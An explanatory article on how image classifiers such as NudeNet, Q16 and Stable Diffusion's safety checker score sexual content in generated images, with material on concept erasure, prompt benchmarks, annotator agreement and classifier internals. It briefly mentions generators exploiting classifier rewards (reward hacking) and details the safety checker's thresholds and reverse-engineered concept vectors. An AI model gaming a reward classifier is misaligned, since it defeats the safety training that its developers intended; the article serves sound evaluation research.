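# Image classifiers as independent measures of sexual content in generated images

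## How generated images are tested for sexual content

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Much of the research on sexual content in such pictures has used Stable Diffusion, an openly available model released in 2022. Its developers trained it on more than two billion captioned images from the web and chose not to remove the pornography. The model can therefore produce nudes on request, and it sometimes produces them when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues tested this in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) with prompts consisting of a nationality and the word "body". Across 50 countries, an average of 35% of the pictures showed explicit nudity.

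Many researchers have tried to stop image generators from producing sexual content. To find out whether a method works, they need to count the sexual images generated before and after applying it, and they usually do this with an image classifier. This is a separate model, trained on example images, that scores how likely a picture is to show some kind of content.

### One evaluation from start to end

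Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) describe a typical test in *SafeDiffusion-R1*. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate images from a public list of 4,703 prompts. They then checked the images with NudeNet, a widely used detector that marks exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score, and counted 646 parts with a score of at least 0.6. After training the model to avoid nudity, they repeated the test with the same prompts, detector and cutoff, and counted 15.

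Researchers do not agree on the cutoff, or threshold. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) uses the same detector but counts an image as exposed if its highest body-part probability reaches 0.50. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, use a threshold of 0.2. Both studies report a flagged rate, which is the share of images that the classifier counts as sexual. The figures 646 and 15 are instead counts of detected body parts, and one image can contribute several.

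Kumar and colleagues also ran Q16, a broader classifier that covers violence and other offensive material as well as sex. In their abstract, they report a fall from 48.9% to 18.07% on Q16 alongside the fall from 646 to 15 detections, but the two results come from different versions of their model. The version with 15 detections scored 33.43% on Q16, and the version that scored 18.07% had 31 detections. Both are still large improvements.

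The same prompt can produce a clothed figure on one run and a nude on the next, because generation starts from random noise, which is determined by a number called the seed. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports tests of 200 prompts with one seed each and then with 20 seeds each, or 4,000 images per model. For the original Stable Diffusion, the two tests gave similar results (68.5% and 67.5% of images flagged). For a model altered by a method called Receler, 3.5% of images were flagged in the single-seed test and 6.3% in the larger one. Only seven images were flagged in the smaller test, so the difference could be due to chance, which is a good reason to generate more images.

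### The prompts

The list of 4,703 prompts is called I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts). Schramowski and colleagues, a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, compiled it to measure how often a model produces inappropriate images from prompts that people really type. They chose 26 keywords covering seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and searched for them on Lexica, a website that stores users' prompts with the resulting images. They kept up to 250 prompts per keyword and removed the duplicates.

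Lexica matched the keyword against the pictures rather than the text of the prompts, so a prompt could enter the list because its picture looked sexual, even if its text was innocent. This largely explains why so few I2P prompts are openly offensive. An automatic toxicity scorer marked only 1.5% of them as toxic. Sexual content is also just one of seven categories, so many of the prompts have nothing to do with sex.

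The I2P prompts produce less nudity than the list's name suggests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, generated one image per I2P prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had three experts label each image. By majority vote, 15.52% of the images showed nudity, or about 730. They also used 500 highly toxic sentences from the message board 4chan as prompts, and 15.00% of the resulting images showed nudity. Crude language often describes nothing that a model could draw, so the test has to examine the images because prompt wording is a poor guide to what they will show.

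Ziv and Sharif found I2P not explicit enough, so they based their main results on 1,000 prompts from a more explicit collection, NSFW-56k, and put the I2P results in an appendix. That seems right for their purpose. I2P measures how often a model produces nudity from mostly ordinary-looking requests. An explicit list tests whether the model still does so when the user asks outright, and a model could do well on I2P but badly on that test.

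### Concept erasure

The safety intervention in these tests is often concept erasure, which means altering a generator so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept, such as nudity. An influential method, Erased Stable Diffusion, changes the predictions that a model makes as it turns noise into an image. A frozen copy of the model makes two predictions, *v*(*c*) with the unwanted concept as its prompt and *v*(∅) with an empty prompt. The difference between them shows how the concept changes the image. The method trains the model to respond to the concept by predicting *v*(∅) − η(*v*(*c*) − *v*(∅)), where η sets the strength, so that a prompt for nudity steers the image away from it. Other methods edit the model's weights by a direct formula, and some, including that of Schramowski and colleagues, leave the weights unchanged and steer each image away from the concept as the model generates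 it.

Researchers also call this unlearning, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, complain that the names and categories differ from paper to paper. They require the altered model to stop producing the target and to keep producing everything else as before. A nudity detector checks only the first requirement, so a model that returned a grey square for every prompt would get a perfect score. Evaluations therefore usually add a measure of image quality, and some erased models score very badly on it. In the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, a method called EraseDiff raised a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, from about 37 to about 308.

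### Why a program does the counting

Schramowski and colleagues compared six versions of the model, generating ten images per I2P prompt, or 47,030 images, for each version. In a separate study of image quality, they paid crowdworkers $0.70 for 25 judgements, which took eight minutes on average, and had three people judge each item. At that rate, having people label one version's I2P images would cost roughly $4,000 and take about 750 hours of work.

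A laboratory could have a human panel label the images once, but it could hardly do so after every adjustment to a method, or for each of the dozen or more methods that a paper may compare. Human panels also change, while a fixed classifier at a fixed threshold gives the same result for the same file whenever and wherever it is run. Panel members would also have to look at all the images, many of them pornographic or violent.

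People still label images, but on a smaller scale. In the study by Chen and colleagues, three experts labelled 8,015 images. The researchers used those labels to choose one of four classifiers, then used the chosen classifier to label the remaining images.

### The errors a classifier can make

In a hypothetical example, people look at 100 generated images and agree that 20 are sexual. A classifier then scores the same images.

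| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not sexual | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Suppose 20 of 100 generated images are sexual, and a classifier flags 16 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. Its recall, the share of sexual images it flags, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of non-sexual images it flags, is 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are sexual, is 16 of 24, or about 67%. The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the same eight mistakes, but the first is a share of the 80 non-sexual images and the second is a share of the 24 flagged images. The classifier flags 24% of the images, although only 20% are sexual.

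Lowering the threshold flags more images, so recall and the false-positive rate can only rise or stay the same. Some papers also give accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. Here it is 88%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 80%.

### Four jobs for one classifier

Which of these errors matters most depends on what the classifier is for, and researchers use the same few classifiers for quite different jobs.

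Developers can use an image classifier to filter training data before they build a generator. The classifier must be fast enough to process billions of images, and it needs high recall because the generator learns from whatever gets through. False positives remove good training images. GLIDE's developers went as far as removing every image with a person in it. Stable Diffusion 2.0's developers filtered its training data for sexual content, but Schramowski and colleagues still found 29% of the images it generated from I2P's sexual prompts inappropriate, compared with 35% for version 1.4. The two versions also have different text encoders, so the filter may not account for all of this small drop.

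A classifier can also block output. Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes with a safety checker that turns a flagged picture black before the user sees it. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) describes the other common kind of block, which rejects the prompt before generation starts. A classifier that blocks output should miss very little, but some false alarms are acceptable because a user whose picture is wrongly blackened only has to try again.

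A classifier used for evaluation should have known error rates that stay about the same for every model compared. Otherwise, a difference between two models may be a difference in the classifier's mistakes. Schramowski and colleagues refused to evaluate with Stable Diffusion's own checker because they considered its false-positive rate too high for measurement, though they thought it suitable for warning users and withholding pictures. Four years later, Ziv and Sharif used it for evaluation alongside NudeNet, citing the detectors' agreement with each other and earlier work that found both in line with human annotators. The two choices may be compatible. Schramowski and colleagues' method often makes small edits, such as putting a nude figure in a bikini, and a checker prone to false positives could flag both pictures and show no improvement. Differences are larger with openly explicit prompts,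 so a less precise checker may be good enough.

The classifier's remaining job is to supply a training reward, a score that the generator learns to increase. A yes-or-no answer is of limited use because the reward must show which of two bad images is less bad. The classifier must also use little compute, since it runs constantly during training. Above all, it must be hard to fool, because the generator will learn whatever raises the score, including ways to exploit the classifier's flaws (reward hacking).

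### How a reward trains an image generator

This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, needs no examples of correct pictures. The generator produces several images from a prompt, a program scores them, and an update to the generator makes the high-scoring images more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with images from the updated generator. Earlier work on image generators mostly rewarded beauty or fidelity to the prompt, but a sexual-content classifier can also supply the score. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) uses a very simple reward, one minus the probability that a public detector assigns to the image being "not safe for work".

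If a generator produces four images from one prompt and the detector gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, the rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.5. Kumar and colleagues use the GRPO algorithm, which subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (about 0.32 here). This gives the four images values of roughly +1.3, +0.6, −0.6 and −1.3. Their generator forms each image in 50 small steps, each with some randomness, and the update raises the probability of the steps that led to images with positive values and lowers it for the others. Because the comparison stays within one prompt, a prompt whose rewards are unusually large or erratic does not dominate the training. A cap on each update and a penalty for drifting too far from the previous version keep the generator from losing its ability to draw everything else.

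Han and Lee train a small controller that steers an image generator away from nudity without changing the generator itself. A score for the finished image doesn't show which of the 50 generation steps went wrong, so they score the image at intervals while it forms. The score combines NudeNet with a moderation service from OpenAI. Calling both at every check was too slow, so they trained a small network to imitate the combined score and used it for the intermediate checks. This network presumably repeats the errors of NudeNet and the moderation service and makes a few new ones.

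Researchers can use the same classifier to provide the reward during training and to evaluate the result, but some deliberately use separate ones. The main experiment in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* uses NudeNet to guide training and Open-NSFW2 as a held-out evaluator, meaning its scores played no part in training.

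## What counts as sexual content, and how far people agree on it

In the worked example above, people agreed that 20 of 100 images were sexual. Real annotators disagree about some images, and researchers also ask them different questions. Some researchers ask whether a body is naked, some whether a picture is pornographic, and some only whether it is "unsafe". A classifier can be accurate on one of these questions and still seem inaccurate to a researcher who is asking another.

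### Four overlapping terms

An image is usually said to contain nudity if it shows bare genitals, buttocks or women's breasts. Sexually explicit content shows a sexual act, or displays the genitals for a sexual purpose. Suggestive content has a sexual tone but need not be explicit, and the people in it may be fully dressed. "Not safe for work" (NSFW) began as a warning about material that people shouldn't open at the office, and it doesn't name any particular content.

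Researchers use "NSFW" to mean different things. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, treat "NSFW nudity" and pornography as synonyms. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VModA*, apply the term to violence, pornography and hate speech, and note that judgements of what is NSFW vary with local law and culture. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, sort generated images into "Safe" and "NSFW", and include political images in their definition of unsafe content.

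A category called "sexual" can be just as mixed. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a set of about 10,000 images for testing safety classifiers, takes its definitions from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E. Its sexual category covers "nudity, sexual acts, sexual services, or content otherwise meant to arouse sexual excitement". A language model supplied further examples, including suggestive poses, sensual dancing and cartoon nudity. A program that detects exposed body parts will not flag a clothed dancer, as its developers intended, but under this definition that can count as a miss.

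### Hard cases

The terms come apart most clearly on images like these:

| Image | Nudity? | Sexually explicit? | Suggestive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical painting of a reclining nude | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Photograph of a breast examination | Yes | No | No |
| Man without a shirt | Depends on the rule | No | Usually not |
| Clothed couple in a sexual position | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Distorted body from a faulty generator | Depends on what is recognisable | Often unclear | Often unclear |

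Whether any of them is NSFW depends on whose policy applies. The medical photograph shows nudity without any sexual purpose, so many people would want a classifier to pass it. But in the taxonomy Qu and colleagues used, "unsafe" also covers images of diagnosis and treatment, so the photograph could be unsafe even if the patient were dressed.

NudeNet has separate labels for exposed male and female chests, so a researcher who adds up its detections has to decide whether to include the male ones. Two studies could decide differently and report different totals for the same pictures.

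Whether a clothed figure in a sexual pose counts as sexual content matters for concept erasure. The method of Schramowski and colleagues often puts a nude figure in a bikini. This fully succeeds if the aim was to remove nudity, but perhaps fails completely if the aim was to remove sexual content, since the pose may not have changed.

Distorted images raise a different problem because they may show nothing definite to judge. Leng and colleagues took 50 crude prompts from 4chan, wrote a harmless version of each, and generated ten images per prompt with seven models. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 80.0% of the images from crude prompts and 75.5% of those from harmless prompts were damaged, with black patches, illegible text or meaningless shapes. The moderation service they used as a classifier rated 99.4% of the damaged images from crude prompts as safe. Those ratings are correct for what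 the images show, but they make a model that damages most of its images look safe.

Qu and colleagues gave their annotators a third option, "not applicable", for images they couldn't make out. This label applied to 29% of the AI-generated images and 13% of the real-world ones, and the researchers left these out of their benchmark. Excluding such images can greatly change the measured rate of sexual content. If 80 of 100 images are unreadable and 10 of the other 20 show nudity, then 10% of all the images show nudity, but 50% of the readable ones do.

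### When every flag on a work of art is an error

A classifier makes an error when it gives an image a different label from the correct one under a given definition. Without a written definition, evaluators cannot count errors consistently. Changing the definition can also make a correct label wrong.

The study by Riccio and colleagues is a good place to see this. Social media platforms often remove artists' nudes, and the researchers wanted to know whether publicly available classifiers could tell such works from pornography. Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against these removals, gave them 143 contemporary works that depicted nudity and that platforms had censored between 2016 and 2023. They added 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection, and 3,043 images from pornographic sections of Reddit. They then ran three classifiers: a version of NudeNet that gives one verdict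 for the whole image, Open-NSFW2, and Private Detector, which the dating app Bumble developed. The share of images that each one flagged was as follows:

| Classifier | Censored art | WikiArt nudes | Reddit pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| Open-NSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

The researchers treated all artistic nudity as safe, so they counted every flag in the first two columns as a false positive. Private Detector has the lowest false positive rates, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography. The researchers concluded that it was more permissive towards nudity and no better at recognising art.

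The classifiers also disagreed with one another. All three flagged five of the 143 censored works and all three passed 55, but they split on the other 83. On the WikiArt images, two of the classifiers flagged female nudes more often than male ones. The rates were 8.3% and 5.5% for NudeNet, and 7.7% and 4.5% for Private Detector. Open-NSFW2's overall rates for the two were almost equal.

If the rule instead counted any visible nudity as positive, the flags would be correct and the passes would be errors, because all 143 censored works depict nudity. NudeNet's false-positive rate of 34.7% would become a recall of 34.7%, and its recall on the WikiArt nudes would be only 8.0%. The same outputs that made the classifier seem too strict would now make it seem to miss most of what it should find. Someone who has altered a generator so that it no longer depicts nudity will probably want this second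 rule, because it also counts painted nudes, while a platform that welcomes art will want the first.

Riccio and colleagues defend the premise that all art is safe by arguing that art tends to be original and complex and to invite contemplation, while pornography tends to be formulaic and to treat people as objects. They accept that there are exceptions and that any such criterion oversimplifies. Some scholars hold that nothing can be both art and pornography, while others see a grey area, which some artists explore on purpose. The dictionary definition that Riccio and colleagues quote depends on whether the maker intended to arouse "erotic rather than aesthetic feelings", but a classifier is given only the picture. A generated image may not even have a maker in this sense, and the nearest substitute is the intention of the person who typed the prompt.

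Another problem is that the researchers labelled the images by source, counting everything from the artists as safe and everything from the Reddit sections as unsafe. They leave the question of how people would sort the same images to future work. The censored works are also an unusual sample because a platform had already removed each one, and they probably include more borderline pictures than art in general does.

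A further experiment in the study suggests that some of the Reddit labels are doubtful. The researchers used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare each picture with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Porn". At its best, this approach passed 84.7% of the censored art and caught 82.8% of the pornography. None of the Reddit images it missed showed intercourse, and most showed women in refined poses and lighting. Some viewers might well call those pictures artistic. The study is therefore good evidence that classifiers treat nude art inconsistently, but its error rates hold only for people who accept its premise.

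### Kappa, the usual measure of agreement

Even with a written definition, people apply it differently. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of images to which two annotators give the same label. This can look impressive when one label is rare, because two people who call almost everything "not sexual" will agree most of the time whatever they think of the difficult images. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

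κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their own overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

Suppose two people label 100 images, and each calls 20 of them sexual. They agree that 15 are sexual and that 75 are not, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. By chance, both would say "sexual" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the images and "not sexual" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which makes *p*ₑ 0.68. Kappa is then 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69.

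Next, the same two people label 100 images from a model altered to avoid nudity. Each now calls only six images sexual, and they again disagree about 10. The observed agreement is still 0.90, but *p*ₑ rises to about 0.887 and kappa falls to 0.11. Kappa falls because sexual images are now rare and the two people disagree about most of the few that either marks, not because they have become careless.

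In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful generated images, two annotators gave the same label to 96.0% of the images, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.562. The paper attributes the gap to the imbalance between the labels. It reports both figures, which is sensible for studies of sexual content too.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. The formula is the same, but *p*ₒ is the share of pairs of annotators who agree, averaged over the images. If three of four people call an image sexual, three of the six pairs agree, so that image contributes 0.5. The chance term uses each label's share of all annotations.

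Researchers often describe kappa values in words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, treats agreement above 0.6 as generally acceptable. Under a convention from Landis and Koch (1977), which *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) follows, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These bands are rough guides, because kappa depends on how common the label is as well as on the annotators.

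### How far annotators agree

Leng and colleagues had two people independently label a random sample of 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. Their labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.786, which is high for this kind of work, but "unsafe" covered all five of the study's categories, so the kappa doesn't measure agreement on sexual images alone. Both annotators also had at least a master's degree in computer science or a related field and had judged unsafe images before, and people with such similar backgrounds may agree more than the public would.

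For nudity, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) report in *RISE* a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 to 0.57 among three or four annotators per image. The annotators had minimal guidance and many borderline cases, and their labels counted as positive only when they chose "explicit violation". Qu and colleagues obtained a similar 0.47 across their 11 unsafe categories, and agreement was nearly the same for AI-generated images (0.46) and real ones (0.49).

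The difference between agreement scores of 0.786 and about 0.5 is weak evidence about which annotators were better, because agreement also depends on the images and labels. Annotators have more to disagree about in a sample with many borderline cases than in a random sample, which contains many easy images such as landscapes. A third label such as "borderline" or "not applicable" gives them another way to disagree. Clear instructions should improve agreement, though none of these studies tested the same annotators with and without them.

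Agreement can fall much lower when the question is about harm. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity together rated 1,000 pairs of prompts and generated images on a five-point scale of harmfulness. Of these pairs, 300 came from a sexually explicit category. The overall reliability was only 0.24. The researchers had deliberately favoured pairs on which earlier raters were split, so ordinary images would surely produce a higher figure. Judging harm is also more personal than judging what an image shows, since two people can agree that a picture shows bare breasts but disagree about whether it harms anyone.

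Some of the disagreement followed the raters' backgrounds. When asked how harmful they themselves found an image, women tended to give higher scores than men, with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The gap is small for any one image, but the make-up of a panel can affect how many borderline images it marks as unsafe. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), however, expert raters and a more diverse group disagreed less about sexual or violent images than about images that reflected social biases.

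### Settling disagreements

A classifier test usually needs one correct answer per image, so researchers have to resolve disagreements between annotators. The two annotators in the study by Leng and colleagues discussed each disagreement until they agreed on a label. Discussion works well for correcting slips, such as when one person overlooks a small figure in the background. In borderline cases, though, the label may depend on who argues better.

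Other studies rely on a majority vote. Qu and colleagues brought in a third annotator when the first two disagreed, and Chen and colleagues had three experts vote on every image. The third vote can favor one label. In *AnimalFarm*, the third annotator labeled 66.2% of the disputed images hateful, and for images produced in conversation with a chatbot the share was 81.9%.

A stricter approach lets annotators choose between "no violation", "borderline" and "explicit", and counts only "explicit" as positive. This suits a claim that a model produces clearly prohibited images, since few readers would dispute the examples. It is less suitable for testing whether a model has stopped producing suggestive images, because it counts every borderline image as safe. If a classifier flags those images, they are scored as false positives.

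The rule for combining people's labels can matter as much as the classifier. In the first kappa example, two people agreed that 15 of 100 images were sexual and disagreed about 10. The share of sexual images is 15% if both people must label an image sexual, 25% if one is enough, and somewhere in between if a third person settles the disagreements. All three rules are defensible, and the choice between them can change the share by ten percentage points before anyone runs a classifier.

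Published labels can also be wrong or inconsistent. Bao and colleagues found inconsistent or controversial labels in five popular collections of NSFW images, checked them by hand and sent corrections to the maintainers. The maintainers of two collections had confirmed the changes by the time the researchers wrote their paper.

### The best score a classifier can reach

A classifier can agree with two annotators more, on average, than they agree with each other. If the annotators disagree about 10% of the images, a classifier that gives one verdict per image can match both of them on the other 90%, and it matches exactly one of them on each disputed image. Its average agreement with the two is therefore at most 95%. In general, the limit is 100% minus half the share of disputed images.

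*Whose Values?* (2025) shows the same thing for text. Two researchers used written guidelines to label 200 social media posts as NSFW or not, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.65. A classifier agreed with one of them at 0.70 and with the other at 0.86. It may have learned a standard close to the second researcher's, but that would not make the standard correct.

A classifier can in principle score 100% against the final labels, but only by matching how researchers settled the disputed images. If 10% of the images are disputed, a classifier that labels every undisputed image correctly and guesses on the rest will score about 95%. Another might reach 98% because its labels on the disputed images happen to match the third annotator's more often. The second classifier should be called more accurate at detecting sexual content only if the written definition clearly supports the third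 annotator.

This matters especially for generators that researchers have altered to avoid nudity. If the alteration removes the obvious nudes first, a larger share of the remaining positives will be borderline. Small differences between two methods may then depend on how the annotators or the classifier treat those images.

Researchers can check how much of a classifier's error comes from disputed cases by scoring the images with unanimous labels separately. *Whose Values?* makes this comparison for a different task, judging whether a post is comprehensible. The classifier's accuracy was 70.3% against the majority label and 74.0% on posts where the annotators all agreed, so human disagreement alone does not explain most of its errors.

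## How classifiers turn an image into a score

Most classifiers return only numbers, without the reasons a human annotator could give. What those numbers mean depends on how the developers built the classifier. Some classifiers list the body parts in a picture, some measure how close the picture is to a stored description, some score the picture as a whole, and some answer a written question about it.

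These classifiers all receive an image as numbers. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels becomes 786,432 numbers, which give the brightness of three colours at each pixel. A neural network multiplies these numbers by weights and adds the results, repeating this through many layers. During training, the developers run labelled examples through the network and gradually adjust the weights until the outputs fit the labels.

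### Detectors of body parts

NudeNet gives each body part it detects a class, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a box that marks its position. An example in the documentation of notAI-tech's *NudeNet* shows an exposed belly with a score of 0.80, in a box 49 pixels wide and 51 high, and a female face with a score of 0.79.

The default version shrinks the picture to 320 × 320 pixels. It then runs a small network from the YOLOv8 family of object detectors, according to a copy of the documentation hosted by Socket, a software-security company. For an image of this size, the network proposes 2,100 boxes in a single pass and gives each box a score for every class. The program then discards boxes with low scores.

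One body part usually produces several overlapping boxes, so the program also has to remove duplicates, which would otherwise count as additional body parts. To measure overlap, it divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover together. Two boxes of 40 × 40 pixels, one shifted 10 pixels to the side, share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, which gives an overlap of 0.6. If the limit is 0.45 and the boxes have scores of 0.81 and 0.74, the program keeps only the one with 0.81.

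NudeNet has 18 classes, of which two are for male and female faces, seven for covered body parts and nine for exposed ones. The covered classes help the network distinguish a breast in a bikini top from a bare one.

Researchers disagree about which exposed classes count as nudity. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) adds up detections from all nine. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) flags an image only if it contains any of four. The table also gives the number of detections that *FlowErase-RL* (2026) reports for FLUX.1 Schnell, a newer image generator, on the I2P prompts before any attempt to remove nudity.

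| Exposed class | Counted by Konovalova and colleagues | Counted by Kim and colleagues | Detections in *FlowErase-RL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armpits | Yes | No | 211 |
| Belly | Yes | No | 158 |
| Feet | Yes | No | 20 |
| Buttocks | Yes | No | 14 |
| Anus | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Female breast | Yes | Yes | 188 |
| Female genitals | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Male breast | Yes | No | 6 |
| Male genitals | Yes | Yes | 4 |

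Armpits, bellies and feet make up 389 of the 602 detections, or 65%. A person in a swimsuit can easily show all three. Only 193 detections belong to the classes that Kim and colleagues count. The exposed belly in NudeNet's documentation would count under the nine-class rule but not under the four-class rule.

The classes have also changed over time. The base detector in an older release from notAI-tech had six classes for exposed body parts, with none for feet, armpits or the anus. That release also included a separate classifier for whole images. Readers therefore can't tell which program a paper used if it names only "NudeNet". Konovalova and colleagues are more careful than most and specify the release (3.4.2), the network and the classes.

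Less is known about the data used to train NudeNet's detector. *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (Akyon and Temizel, 2023) describes a 2019 NudeNet dataset that labels each picture as safe, sexy or nude. Training a detector also requires boxes, which those labels don't supply. A user's request for details of the detector's training data was still open in Ecosyste.ms's copy of the project's public issue list. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the network learned from any paintings or generated images.

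This kind of detector has no class for a sexual act, a pose or a facial expression, so it cannot report one even when the picture shows one clearly. It also doesn't detect how the parts relate to one another. As a result, a medical photograph and a pornographic one could produce the same list of parts.

The default network is also weak on small figures. In a generated picture 1,024 pixels wide, a body part 40 pixels across shrinks to about 12 pixels before the network processes it. The developers offer a larger network that works at 640 × 640, where the same part would be 25 pixels across, but users have to download it separately.

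### Classifiers built on CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. OpenAI trained the two networks together on 400 million pictures with captions, so that a picture and its own caption would get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

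cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. The denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths. For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The highest possible cosine is 1, but even a good caption often has a cosine of only 0.2 or 0.3 with its picture, so small differences matter.

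#### Q16

Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting introduced Q16 in 2022 to find offensive pictures in large datasets. It is named after question 16 in a standard questionnaire about datasets, which asks about offensive content. Q16 leaves CLIP unchanged and adds only two trained vectors, *p*₀ for acceptable pictures and *p*₁ for offensive ones. These vectors replace written descriptions, but training sets their values directly, so they need not match any real phrase.

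The training pictures came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a collection of photographs that people had rated from 1 to 5 for their moral content. The researchers treated average ratings below 2.5 as offensive and those above 3.5 as acceptable, and left out the pictures in between. For a new picture with vector *x*, the rule is:

flag if cos(*x*, *p*₁) > cos(*x*, *p*₀)

If a picture's cosine is 0.23 with the offensive vector and 0.21 with the other, Q16 flags it. CLIP usually turns such cosines into a score by multiplying them by 100, raising *e* to each result and taking the offensive share of the total. The score here is *e*²³ / (*e*²³ + *e*²¹), or about 0.88. Cosines of 0.07 and 0.05 would give the same score, although the picture would be far from both vectors. Q16 measures only which vector is closer, so it gives one of the two labels to every picture, including a blank or badly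 damaged one.

#### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion uses a separate cutoff for each concept instead of comparing two alternatives. It stores 17 concept vectors *c*ᵢ, each with its own threshold *t*ᵢ, and applies this rule:

flag if cos(*x*, *c*ᵢ) > *t*ᵢ for at least one *i*

Suppose a picture has cosines of 0.17, 0.21 and 0.18 with three of the concepts, and their thresholds are 0.19, 0.20 and 0.20. The second cosine exceeds its threshold by 0.01, so the checker flags the picture. If a picture matches one of three further vectors, which concern young children, the code in effect lowers the other thresholds by 0.01. A cosine of 0.195 would then be high enough for a flag where the threshold is normally 0.20.

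The developers published the vectors but not the words they encode. Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out the words in 2022 and found that all 17 concepts were sexual. The checker has no concept for violence, so a low rate of flagged images is no evidence that a model avoids gore.

#### What a CLIP vector leaves out

A CLIP vector describes the whole scene, including the setting, the style and what people are doing, so a classifier built on it can respond to a sexual scene with no exposed body parts. But the vector doesn't show which part of the picture raised the similarity. CLIP also usually works on a picture of only 224 × 224 pixels, so small details can disappear.

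The stored vectors also limit what the classifier can find. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of unsafe prompts and images, reports that Q16 detects violence, illegal activities and disturbing content well but does not identify pornographic images accurately. The training data may explain this, since photographs chosen to illustrate good and bad conduct probably include little pornography.

Researchers often combine Q16 with NudeNet for this reason. Konovalova and colleagues count an image as inappropriate if Q16 flags it or if NudeNet finds any of the nine exposed classes. They attribute the detections to Q16 alone in their table captions and explain the combined rule only in the appendix. Under that rule, a bare foot is enough for an image to count as inappropriate, so a reader who sees only the captions could badly misunderstand the percentages.

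### Classifiers trained on whole pictures

The most direct approach is to collect pictures, label each one and train a network to predict the label. Developers usually start with a network that already recognises everyday objects, replace its last layer and continue training it on their own pictures, which is called fine-tuning.

*Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* uses a detector of this type as its reward. The detector's developer, Falconsai, fine-tuned a vision transformer on about 80,000 pictures labeled "normal" or "nsfw" but did not publish the pictures. The model shrinks each picture to 224 × 224 pixels and cuts it into 196 squares. Each square becomes a vector, and successive layers mix information between the squares, so a person's pose can affect the result even when it extends across many of them.

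The last layer produces one number per label, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into scores that add up to 1:

score(nsfw) = *e*^*z*₁ / (*e*^*z*₀ + *e*^*z*₁)

Here *z*₀ is the logit for "normal" and *z*₁ the logit for "nsfw". If they are 1.0 and 1.4, the score for "nsfw" is about 0.60. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, so 5.0 and 5.4 would give the same result.

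Some classifiers have more than two classes. *FlowErase-RL* trains its generator with the detector NSFW-Detection-DL and uses two of its scores, "Neutral" and one labelled "Sensitive" in the paper (other descriptions of the detector label it "Porn"). The nudity part of the reward is the neutral score minus twice the sensitive score. A picture with a neutral score of 0.9 and a sensitive score of 0.1 gets 0.7, while one with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 gets −0.2. The second picture is rated more likely neutral than not, but its reward is negative because the sensitive score is doubled.

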